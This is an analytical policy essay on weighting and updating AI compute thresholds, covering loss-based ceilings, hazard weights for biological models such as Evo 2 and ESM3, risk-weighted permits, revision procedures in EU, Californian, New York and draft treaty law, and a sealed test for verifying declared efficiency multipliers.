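A limit on pretraining loss doesn't require anyone to decide whether the multiplier for Davidson's hypothetical company is 2.5 or 3.3, and the company doesn't have to describe its methods. The limit automatically accounts for better training text and for improvements that help only in large runs.

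A developer can also watch the loss during training and stop before it crosses the limit. It would need to leave a margin, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops quickly.

But losses can't be added up. Two models with losses of 0.75 aren't equivalent to one with a loss of 1.50, and their losses don't combine into any other figure a treaty could use. A country that wanted to trade a large training run for several small ones would have to use the reference curve again to convert the losses back into compute. Loss can therefore set a ceiling for each model, but it can't serve as the unit of a national budget, as ODP-tonnes do for ozone-depleting substances.

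The ceiling would also loosen as reinforcement learning improved. At the average k, Ivanov's gain of 6.9 points a year at constant loss equals a factor of about 5.5 a year in effective compute, with a range of 3.3 to 9.2. Even the low end is more than twice the error of a factor of 1.5 tolerated under the ozone treaty, and the error would recur every year.

A regulator could cover part of the gap with a second check after reinforcement learning. Suppose a company needed a permit if a raw model's log-perplexity fell below 0.89 or if the finished model scored more than 145 on the index. GPT-4.5 would need one under the first rule and o3 under the second, while GPT-4o and o1 would need none. The regulator could use both thresholds without deciding how many index points a given drop in loss was worth.

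## Weighting by hazard: biological models and risk-weighted permits

Pretraining loss and general test scores measure a model's ability, whatever its purpose. A hazard weight would instead count computing more heavily in fields where mistakes or misuse could do the most harm. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, is probably the closest a government has come to adopting one. Its two reporting thresholds, 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for biology, in effect gave biological training a weight of 1,000. The lower threshold applied to models trained using "primarily biological sequence data" (quoted in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*).

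### Where the factor of 1,000 came from

The order didn't explain the figure, though the reason for singling out biology is clearer. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a worry that AI tools for designing biological molecules could help someone create new pathogens or toxins, or get past the checks meant to catch them. That supports a lower threshold for biology but doesn't explain why it should be a thousand times lower.

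The drafters may simply have based the thresholds on the size of existing models. Biological models were much smaller than chatbots, and the leading ones took 10²² FLOP or more to train. One Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six, and Epoch AI counted more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of it. The general threshold was also close to existing models, a little above the largest known in 2023. If the drafters chose the thresholds this way, the factor of 1,000 between them mostly reflects how much more compute general models used.

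An ODP has a firmer basis than the thousandfold weight on biological compute. Halon-1301's weight of 10 came from atmospheric models, but nobody had calculated that a FLOP used on proteins does a thousand times as much harm as one used on text.

It isn't obvious how a regulator would weight compute by biological hazard. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, distinguishes two dangers. Chatbots could help more people carry out a biological attack, whereas specialised biological models could make an attack far more devastating. To put both on one scale, a regulator would need to estimate how many extra attacks are as bad as one much worse attack, and there is very little data on either.

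### No successor in American law

Later bills in Congress have kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and dropped the 10²³ threshold. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* came closest to a hazard rule. It covered general-purpose models and models designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking. The threshold for both was 10²⁶ operations, so compute for biological models would have had a weight of 1, the same as for general-purpose models.

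Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that also has a single threshold of 10²⁶. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, uses the same threshold but covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. It would probably not cover a model trained purely on DNA, however large, even though the draft's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons.

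The executive branch has mostly focused on laboratories and suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments, including those that begin with a computer-generated design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. A second policy, from 5 November, requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order. These duties do not necessarily apply to AI developers.

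Screening DNA orders has something in common with the ozone treaty, which counts tonnes of gas because they are easier to measure than damage. A biological design is harmless until someone makes it, and an order for DNA is a physical transaction that a supplier can inspect. However, the Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the US standards agency, NIST, that current screening tools might fail to recognise new sequences designed by AI.

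### The largest biological models

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, introduced one of the largest biological models and compared its training compute with that of other models. The table below applies the order's implied weight to the paper's figures. ESM3 designs proteins, and Evo 1 and Evo 2 work with DNA. Llama 3.1 is an ordinary language model, so its weight is 1.

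| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Weighted compute (FLOP) | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 2.25 × 10²⁷ | Anyone |
| ESM3, 98 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 1.07 × 10²⁷ | Users of the developer's online service |
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁶ | Closed |
| ESM3, 1.4 billion | about 1.5 × 10²² | about 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Anyone |
| Evo 1, 7 billion | 1.26 × 10²² | 1.26 × 10²⁵ | Anyone |
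| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | Anyone |

The figure for the small ESM3 is a rough estimate, which assumes that it was trained on as much data as the large one and so needed a seventieth of the compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ for the smallest version, but Brixi and colleagues and ESM3's developers list that number for the largest.

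The correction matters because anybody can download and run the small version, while people can use the large one only through an online service with a safety filter. The order would probably have covered the large version but not the small one, even though the small one may pose the greater risk of misuse by outsiders.

The weight also implies a strong claim about Evo 2, which would count for more than 60 times as much as Llama 3.1 even though it took about a sixteenth of the compute.

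Biological models have passed the old threshold more slowly than once seemed likely. Epoch AI's first analysis found that their training compute had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. Its later *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* described a steep rise from 2017 to 2021, then a relative slowdown. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM, which finished training in mid-2023.

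### Does more compute mean more hazard?

Compute does matter within a single family of models. The developers' announcement of Biohub's *ESM3* compares versions with between 1.4 and 98 billion parameters on a difficult protein-design task. The larger ones succeeded more often, and extra training on feedback widened the gap. The developers had an interest in showing that scale improves performance, but a comparison within one family at least holds most of the design and training method constant.

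The pattern is weaker across the field. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, reports "only modest or inconsistent scaling effects" compared with text models. It says experts suspect that data is the tighter constraint, but leaves the question open.

Specialised models can also beat larger general ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a November 2025 comparison in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and finding the mutations that change it, although further training might close the gap. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised biology models. A specialised tool with a tenth of the large ESM3's compute would be almost exactly at the old threshold.

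A model's purpose may therefore be a better guide to its hazard than its size. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* sorts its database by what each model does. General-purpose models, including ESM3, Evo 2 and some chatbots, make up about 13%. Tools that predict the properties of pathogens are a smaller group, but Epoch considers them particularly relevant to security. A regulator who looked only at the largest training runs could easily miss them.

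*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about thresholds. Smaller models sometimes match larger ones, and the paper calls thresholds impractical for biological tools because they need so little compute. According to Qureshi and colleagues' summary, it also argues that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues disagree, judging that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they stress that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them by experiment.

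None of this evidence measures harm directly. The tests cover useful scientific skills, and whether those skills lead to an attack depends on laboratories, materials and people. Compute may be a fair guide to which of two similar protein models designs proteins better, but there is hardly any basis for using it to compare the danger of a protein model with that of a chatbot.

### Weighting the data instead

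Evo 2's developers trained the model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model predicted the genomes of such viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random.

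The developers could have included those viruses and used the same number of FLOP. A compute weight would then be the same for both versions, though the one trained on the viruses would presumably be more hazardous. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a particular task could undo the protection gained by excluding the viruses. Anyone can download the model and try this.

Some proposals would control the data directly. Epoch AI estimates that only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses are known pathogens, so a narrow restriction would not affect most research. Governments also have some leverage over the data. CSET notes that the United States owns, funds or supports many of the biggest biological databases.

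It is unclear how much a model can learn about viruses from the data that remains after viral data is removed. Living things share ancestors, so a model might pick up some of the same knowledge from related organisms, in which case restricting viral data would achieve little. Evo 2's results are encouraging on this point, but they come from one model. Existing databases have also been widely copied, so a restriction would probably be more effective for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

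RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index in 2025 to evaluate advanced biological AI tools. RAND followed it with the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) presented the index at a seminar and argued that these tools pose a different kind of threat from language models and need structured monitoring.

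A list of rated tools would resemble the ozone treaty's annex more closely than a compute threshold does. Officials could look up a tool and apply the restrictions its rating required. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework of this sort, in which developers sort tools by risk, vary access by user and check that users are legitimate. But a low-risk model, unlike CFC-113, can become riskier through retraining while keeping the same name, so the ratings would need constant updating. They would also still be expert judgements with no natural unit.

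### How much biology makes a model biological?

The executive order applied its lower threshold only if the training data was "primarily" biological, which left a large gap for models trained on mixed data. Epoch AI's example is Galactica, a language model that took more than 10²³ operations to train. Its training data included protein and genetic databases, but these were a minority of the data, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply.

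A bigger model could have trained on far more biological data without its developer having to report it under the order. Epoch AI points out that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens, enough to include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences. If each protein has 300 amino acids and each amino acid is one token, the proteins make up 2.1 trillion tokens, or 21% of the data. Training on them would take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as all of Evo 2's training.

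A developer could exploit this. A purely biological run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁷ with the weight of 1,000. If the developer adds slightly more than the same amount of training on ordinary text, biology falls below half and the run counts as about 4 × 10²⁴. Doubling the actual compute reduces the weighted total by a factor of about 500, though the model may not have lost any of its biological knowledge.

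An obvious repair is to apply the weight only to the biological share, s:

weighted compute = C × (1 + 999s)

Adding text would then never reduce the total. But with a weight this large, a small share of biological data would make up most of the total. A chatbot trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on data that is 1% biological sequences would count as 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the general threshold. Its developer would probably delete the sequences, so the formula would in effect restrict training data. It wouldn't cover scientific papers in plain English, though models can learn biology from those too.

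Someone would also have to decide how to measure the share of biological data. Suppose a developer trains a model on three trillion tokens of text and six trillion letters of DNA. If each letter is a token, as in Evo 2, the data is 67% biological. If the tokenizer groups six letters into each token, the share drops to 25%. A rule could set a standard unit such as bytes, but a byte of English and a letter of DNA don't contain the same amount of information.

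The order in which a model sees its data is another problem. Epoch AI mentions a version of Meta's LLaMA that researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. The last stage of such a model's training can be entirely about biology while biology's share of its training as a whole stays tiny. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* warns that developers can easily manipulate definitions based on percentages.

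Even a perfect measure of each model's hazard would leave out the hazard of models used together. Hopkins notes that one biological model's output can be another's ideal input. NTI reports that coding agents can now write and run biological software from researchers' high-level instructions. A general agent with no DNA in its training data could operate a small specialised tool, and the pair might be more hazardous than the sum of their hazard weights. ODPs avoid this problem because the combined damage from two gases is close enough, for the treaty's purposes, to the sum of the damage from each.

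### Risk-weighted permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Joel Christoph proposes a weight that depends partly on how a developer behaves. A regulator would use compute and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and would cap the total compute available for them. Developers would need tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and a "risk multiplier" based on their findings would raise or lower the number of permits that developer needed. Strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would lower the multiplier.

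Christoph gives no values, so the following numbers are invented. If one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 100 permits. For the same run, a careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150 permits and a careful one with a multiplier of 0.5 needs 50. At $1 million per permit, the careless developer could save $100 million on permits by matching the careful one, and would save money overall if the security or testing needed to do so cost less than that.

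The main attraction of Christoph's multiplier is that it would reward a developer for improving its conduct even if it trained the same model. An ODP gives a chemical company a reason to switch gases, but the weight doesn't change if the company handles the same gas more carefully.

That also makes the weight much less stable. A molecule's low potency is permanent, but a thief can copy a model and run it without the developer's filters. A company might also earn a low multiplier by promising to keep a model behind an online service, as the large ESM3 is, and then break the promise by releasing it. The regulator could hold back some permits until later or impose a fine, but neither would undo the training run, which would already be over.

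If the regulator fixed the number of permits, the cap on actual compute would also change with the multiplier. With 600 permits, developers could do four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at a multiplier of 1.5, or twelve at 0.5, so better safeguards would triple the amount of training allowed. That may be a good trade-off if misuse is the only concern. It looks worse if the concern is developers losing control of more capable models, because a filter against dangerous questions from customers does little to prevent that.

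The ozone treaty rewards conduct by deducting destroyed gas, without changing the gas's ODP. An AI agreement could similarly fix the hazard weight for a type of model and give a limited credit for safeguards that an outsider has verified. Withdrawing the credit would be easier than changing a weight that affected every calculation.

Permits in raw compute would also loosen as algorithms improved. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a permit would cover about six times as much effective compute after a year, a larger change than the threefold gap between the best and worst developers in the example above. The regulator would also have to apply an efficiency weight, and errors in the two weights would compound.

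Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, so regulators would need evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses as well as permits. He also warns that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run, developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and governments could use the monitoring to surveil private companies. He notes that carbon markets took years to calibrate, partly because regulators issued too many permits. But he sees bank capital rules, which also weight by risk, as a sign that such trade-offs are manageable, and concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none.

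That conclusion seems right only if the multiplier's errors are mostly in size rather than direction. A carbon price that is too low still discourages emissions, but a multiplier that rewarded impressive paperwork would give the largest compute allowances to the companies best at producing it.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market that rewards efficiency to make AI more accessible and reduce its energy use. Efficient methods also let developers do more under a compute limit, so a market designed for sustainability could make a safety limit outdated sooner.

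### Europe's criteria without a formula

The EU's AI Act shows how a regulator can take hazard into account without calculating a weight. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters;
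- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used in training;
- the types of input and output;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations;
- the model's reach among businesses in the EU;
- the number of registered users.

The annex lists biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output, but it doesn't give them a multiplier or rank the criteria. Officials could note that Evo 2 works with DNA and then allow for the viruses missing from its training data when they looked at its test results. The criteria based on registered users fit open models less well, since people can download those models without registering.

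This flexibility means developers can't work out in advance whether a model will be designated, and rivals may suspect favouritism. Designation is also a yes-or-no decision for each model. It can trigger a duty to assess and reduce risks, but it provides no way to calculate how many biological models should count as much as one large chatbot under a shared limit.

Biological models face an earlier obstacle, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines suggest that a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The American order used the same threshold to bring biological models in, but the European criteria seem to leave them out.

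Hopkins thinks the Commission could solve this by accepting that proteins and DNA are languages, since the guidelines don't require the language to be human. Qureshi and colleagues think that reading is hard to defend. The guidelines justify the test on the grounds that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they list models of "physical systems" among those out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues' argument fits the wording better, but the guidelines aren't binding and allow an exception for models that show unusual generality in some other way. Hopkins suggests that ESM3 could qualify because it works across protein sequence, structure and function.

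Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy. It would require the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3, and they would like the Commission to revise the guidelines too. Amending the Act so that Annex XIII applied to any model would be more robust but take much longer. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls. The proposed Biotech Act would set up a biosecurity advisory group whose remit includes AI models used in biology, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

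## How AI laws and draft agreements change their numbers

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without a new law, but hasn't. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which only their legislatures can change. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would let one official change its limits overnight, though only for 30 days. Apart from that emergency power, these procedures are probably too slow for a number that depends on algorithmic progress.

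### Europe's unused power

Under paragraph 3 of *Article 51*, as published on the EU's official AI Act Service Desk website, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments can block but not rewrite. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The article sets no timetable for reviews and no method for deciding that the threshold is out of date.

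The 27 July 2026 version of the AI Act still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵, although the EU had just amended other parts of the Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that a February internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

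It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall, and "state of the art" could support either. A regulator who wants to watch only the frontier would raise it, because cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But better algorithms get more ability out of each FLOP, so catching every model above a fixed level of ability would mean lowering it. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since late 2023, a threshold that tracked ability would now be about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the 10²³ at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

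### Two American states

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans, requires a yearly review of its definition of a "frontier model", which includes the 10²⁶ figure. The California Department of Technology assesses recent evidence and recommends to the Legislature whether to change the definition, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Any change then needs a vote of the Legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, and in August the State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report.

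The department must consider comments from industry and academics, and follow federal definitions where they fit the law's purpose. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. These preferences favour raw FLOP over any weighted unit, because a developer can estimate FLOP before training but can't measure a benchmark score until the model exists, and most of the evidence for an efficiency multiplier is secret. The department will probably keep counting FLOP, whatever number it recommends.

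An earlier version of the bill let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of that power, which made the definition harder to change once the bill became law, among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes an increase in the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

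New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report every year from January 2028, with "recommended updates to this article, if any". The act has no list of factors like California's. The office can also write regulations, including new reporting duties, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the 10²⁶ threshold is in the statute, so changing it presumably takes another statute.

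Lawmakers can change these numbers quickly. The governor signed the first version of the law on 19 December 2025, lawmakers introduced an amendment with California's thresholds on 6 January, and she signed the amendment on 27 March. However, she had already negotiated the changes with them, and the law did not yet bind anyone.

New York's threshold may be out of date on the day it takes effect. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that. If he counted compute as the law requires, similar releases in 2027 would need no such report, and the office's first recommendations would still be a year away. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a favourable Reason Foundation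 commentary on SB 53, says the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

### An emergency power that lasts 30 days

Scher cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

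A technical body would maintain these numbers, under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

For evidence, the technical body could require an evaluation of any model trained in a declared run, to find out what a given number of FLOP now achieves. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. Neither American state has attached such a testing programme to its review.

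No government has adopted the draft, so nobody has changed a threshold under it, but one of its limits has already changed in writing. A related version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies sets a limit twice as high as the one the book calls clearly safe, with a footnote that leaves later changes to the treaty's own procedures.

The 30-day rule makes the old limit the default. Suppose a new training method makes 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous and the director-general cuts the limit to 10²³. A government that preferred the higher limit would only have to withhold its approval for a month. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it makes a limit that has become too loose just as hard to tighten.

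Scher and colleagues also provide for a review conference every three years, a practice they take from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also borrowed from that treaty. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years and have never amended it. Nuclear physics changes slowly enough for this to work, but Scher and colleagues accept that even three years may be too long for AI.

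### How quickly a number goes wrong

An ozone-depletion potential that is wrong by 20 or 50% can stay in the treaty for decades, because the error doesn't grow. If an annex listed an efficiency multiplier and the true one kept rising threefold a year, the true value would be 50% above the listed one after:

12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3) = 4.4 months

A gap of 20% would take two months. At sixfold a year, the figures are 2.7 months and 1.2 months.

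The table shows how much the multiplier would grow during the delays built into each procedure. The European rows cover only the period for objections after the Commission has chosen its number. The Californian row runs from the June 2026 deadline for comments to January 2028, when an ordinary law passed in 2027 would likely take effect at the earliest.

| Delay | Length | Growth at 3 times a year | Growth at 6 times a year |
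|---|---|---|---|
| EU objection period | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| EU objection period, extended | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| California, from comments to a new law | 19 months | 5.7 | 17 |
| MIRI draft, between review conferences | 3 years | 27 | 216 |
| Ozone treaty, between scientific assessments | 4 years | 81 | 1,300 |

Even the shortest of these delays introduces an error equal to most or all of what has been accepted under the ozone treaty. A regulator could instead choose the number that will be right on the day it takes effect, but that requires forecasting the rate of progress, and the published estimates differ too much to give a good forecast.

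### Why anyone would want a fixed number

A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run needs to know whether the run is legal. If the limit falls during the run, the company may have to abandon a model it has mostly paid for. Bertuzzi describes the European dispute as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability.

Fixed numbers also give lobbyists fewer opportunities. A yearly review lets them argue for a higher limit every year, and the companies with the most to gain also know the most about their own algorithms. Without a scheduled review, someone has to make the political effort to start a change.

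Revising the weights would also have a larger effect for compute than for gases. A new weight for CFC-113 might change a country's total by a few per cent, but raising everyone's multiplier from 3 to 6 would halve the computing they could do. Governments would hardly treat that as a technical correction, and each new expert estimate could lead them to renegotiate the whole agreement.

Still, the case for a fixed number is weaker than it looks, at least for a cap. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute can produce more capable models, so a government that leaves the number alone relaxes its limit every year without a vote. The certainty a fixed number provides is mostly about paperwork. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it, but it is hard to find one that doesn't require a new agreement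 each time.

### Limits that fall on a schedule

The simplest option is to write the reductions into the law. The ozone treaty did this with quantities, for example by lowering developed countries' HCFC limits in steps. No AI law in force does this with a compute threshold, so for AI it is only a suggestion.

A schedule needs an assumed rate, which will be wrong, but it can be quite wrong and still do better than a fixed number. Suppose a law cuts its limit to a third every year:

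| True yearly progress | Fixed limit after two years | Falling limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 36 times too loose | 4 times too loose |
| 3 times | 9 times too loose | correct |
| 2 times | 4 times too loose | 2.25 times too strict |
| None | correct | 9 times too strict |

The two do equally badly when the true rate is the square root of the assumed one, here about 1.7. Most central estimates for language models are higher. If a treaty also slowed research, progress might drop below 1.7, and the schedule would then be too strict.

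Yearly steps cause a smaller problem, because a company that wanted the higher limit would start its run in late December. The law would have to specify whether the limit on the first or last day of training applies. Cutting the limit by about 24% every quarter gives the same yearly reduction in smaller steps.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests making companies wait perhaps nine months before using a new model for AI research. This rule would loosen over time without anyone revising a number, because better models would become available for research as their waiting periods ended. But if AI progress sped up, the permitted models would also start improving faster about nine months later.

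### Formulas and silent approval

A published formula would replace the assumed rate with a measured one. American merger law already uses such a formula. Companies must notify the government of deals above a certain value, and the Federal Trade Commission updates that value each year in line with gross national product. The formula prevents a yearly argument about the threshold because almost everyone accepts the statistic it uses. AI has no equivalent statistic. If a formula were tied to a benchmark index, every later correction to the scores would change its result, and the parties would argue about the index instead.

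Lifland and colleagues make a looser, explicitly tentative proposal. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish. The government would adjust these minimums according to measured capability, perhaps using Epoch's index. The two minimums leave 5% for everything else, so raising either by one percentage point would take away a fifth of that. Adjustments that sensitive would need better measurements than the index provides.

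A panel of experts could also set the number, which would then stand unless the parties objected. The EU's delegated acts work this way, although the Commission is a political body rather than a scientific panel. Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, which is easier than its procedure for amendments. Once that treaty's executive council recommends a technical change, it counts as approved if no country objects within 90 days. A single objection sends it to the full conference.

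The procedure works best for changes that matter little to most countries. A new efficiency multiplier would matter a great deal to all of them, so at least one would probably object every time. Requiring several objections to block a change would help, but not in a council with only two members.

### How long a margin lasts

A regulator can also set the limit well below the level that seems dangerous, to leave room for algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and describe it as a buffer against better algorithms. Arms treaties offer a partial precedent, since START I set limits that required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. But those limits didn't have to allow for existing warheads becoming several times more powerful every year, whereas a compute limit has to allow for better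 algorithms.

A tenfold margin lasts about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 15 months if it improves sixfold. One large discovery could use up most of that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a discovery of that size, the rest of a tenfold margin would last less than four months at the threefold rate.

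This is why their draft also restricts research. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only training methods on an approved list, so a developer couldn't apply a new discovery to them without approval. If the restrictions worked, the multiplier would stay nearly constant and the limit would rarely need changing. But if research continued in secret, the limit would loosen and inspectors wouldn't know by how much.

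For a cap without a research ban, the most promising combination is probably a margin and a scheduled reduction, with a panel that can propose a different rate. If the parties couldn't agree, the limit would keep falling. Nobody has tried this for AI, and it would be harsh if progress stopped. But companies that thought the reductions were too steep would have a reason to produce evidence about their own algorithms.

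## Checking a declared efficiency multiplier without revealing the training method

Evidence about a company's algorithms helps a regulator only if somebody can check it. Any well-equipped laboratory can work out the ODP of CFC-12 from public chemistry, but an efficiency multiplier depends on a training method that the company keeps secret. Under a weighted limit, the company also gains by declaring the multiplier too low. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute and the company's true multiplier is 5. The company may then use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of actual compute. If it declares 2.5, it may use twice as much, and its model will have double the permitted effective compute.

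A good check would reveal very little beyond the multiplier. If the regulator required disclosure of the training method, a leak would give it to every competitor. The leak would also undermine the limit, since they could all do more with the same chips.

Checking how much compute a company used is easier than checking how efficiently it used that compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, lists the amount of compute and its division between training and use among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon, but it doesn't list efficiency. Inspectors can count chips, and large clusters are hard to hide. But two training runs that use the same chips for the same number of weeks can look alike from outside, even if one training method is five times as efficient as the other.

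### A sealed test, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for checking a multiplier. The following one is a construction from published parts, most of which their inventors designed for other purposes:

1. The regulator and the developer agree on a reference recipe, a formula for the scaling curves, and the size of training run at which the multiplier will count.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of its training code, data and settings. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.
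3. The inspectors then choose the test text and the exact sizes of the test runs.
4. In a sealed facility, computers check the developer's files against the hash and train models of each size with both recipes.
5. A program that both sides have read measures the models' losses (per byte, so that tokenizers don't matter), fits a curve to each recipe and calculates the multiplier.
6. The facility releases only an interval, such as 3 to 4.5, and erases everything else.
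7. When the developer trains its real model, inspectors check that it uses the recipe behind the hash.

The developer has to commit to its recipe before the inspectors choose the text, so it can't tailor the recipe to the test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sequence to audit finished models.

The interval protects the company's secret, but the wider it is, the more it can penalize the company. The ozone treaty applies the highest value when it gives a range for an HCFC. If an AI treaty did the same, a company with a true multiplier of 3 and an interval of 3 to 4.5 would be counted at 4.5 and lose a third of its computing allowance. Even that interval would give competitors some useful information. A narrower one would be fairer but would reveal more, as would frequent tests.

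### How big the test runs have to be

The recipe's multiplier may depend on the size of the run, so a small test can give the wrong multiplier for a large run. In the extended version of Davidson's example, a test at 10²⁴ FLOP would find a multiplier of 1.4. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute would then permit a run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that size the multiplier is about 4.2, so the run's effective compute would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the limit.

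The facility therefore has to fit curves for both recipes and extend them to the size of the real run. In Davidson's example, the multiplier grows as C^0.26. The table shows the effect of a small error in that exponent when the real run takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Largest test run (FLOP) | Error in the multiplier if the exponent is off by 0.05 | If it is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
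| 10²³ | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 10²⁴ | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10²⁵ | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

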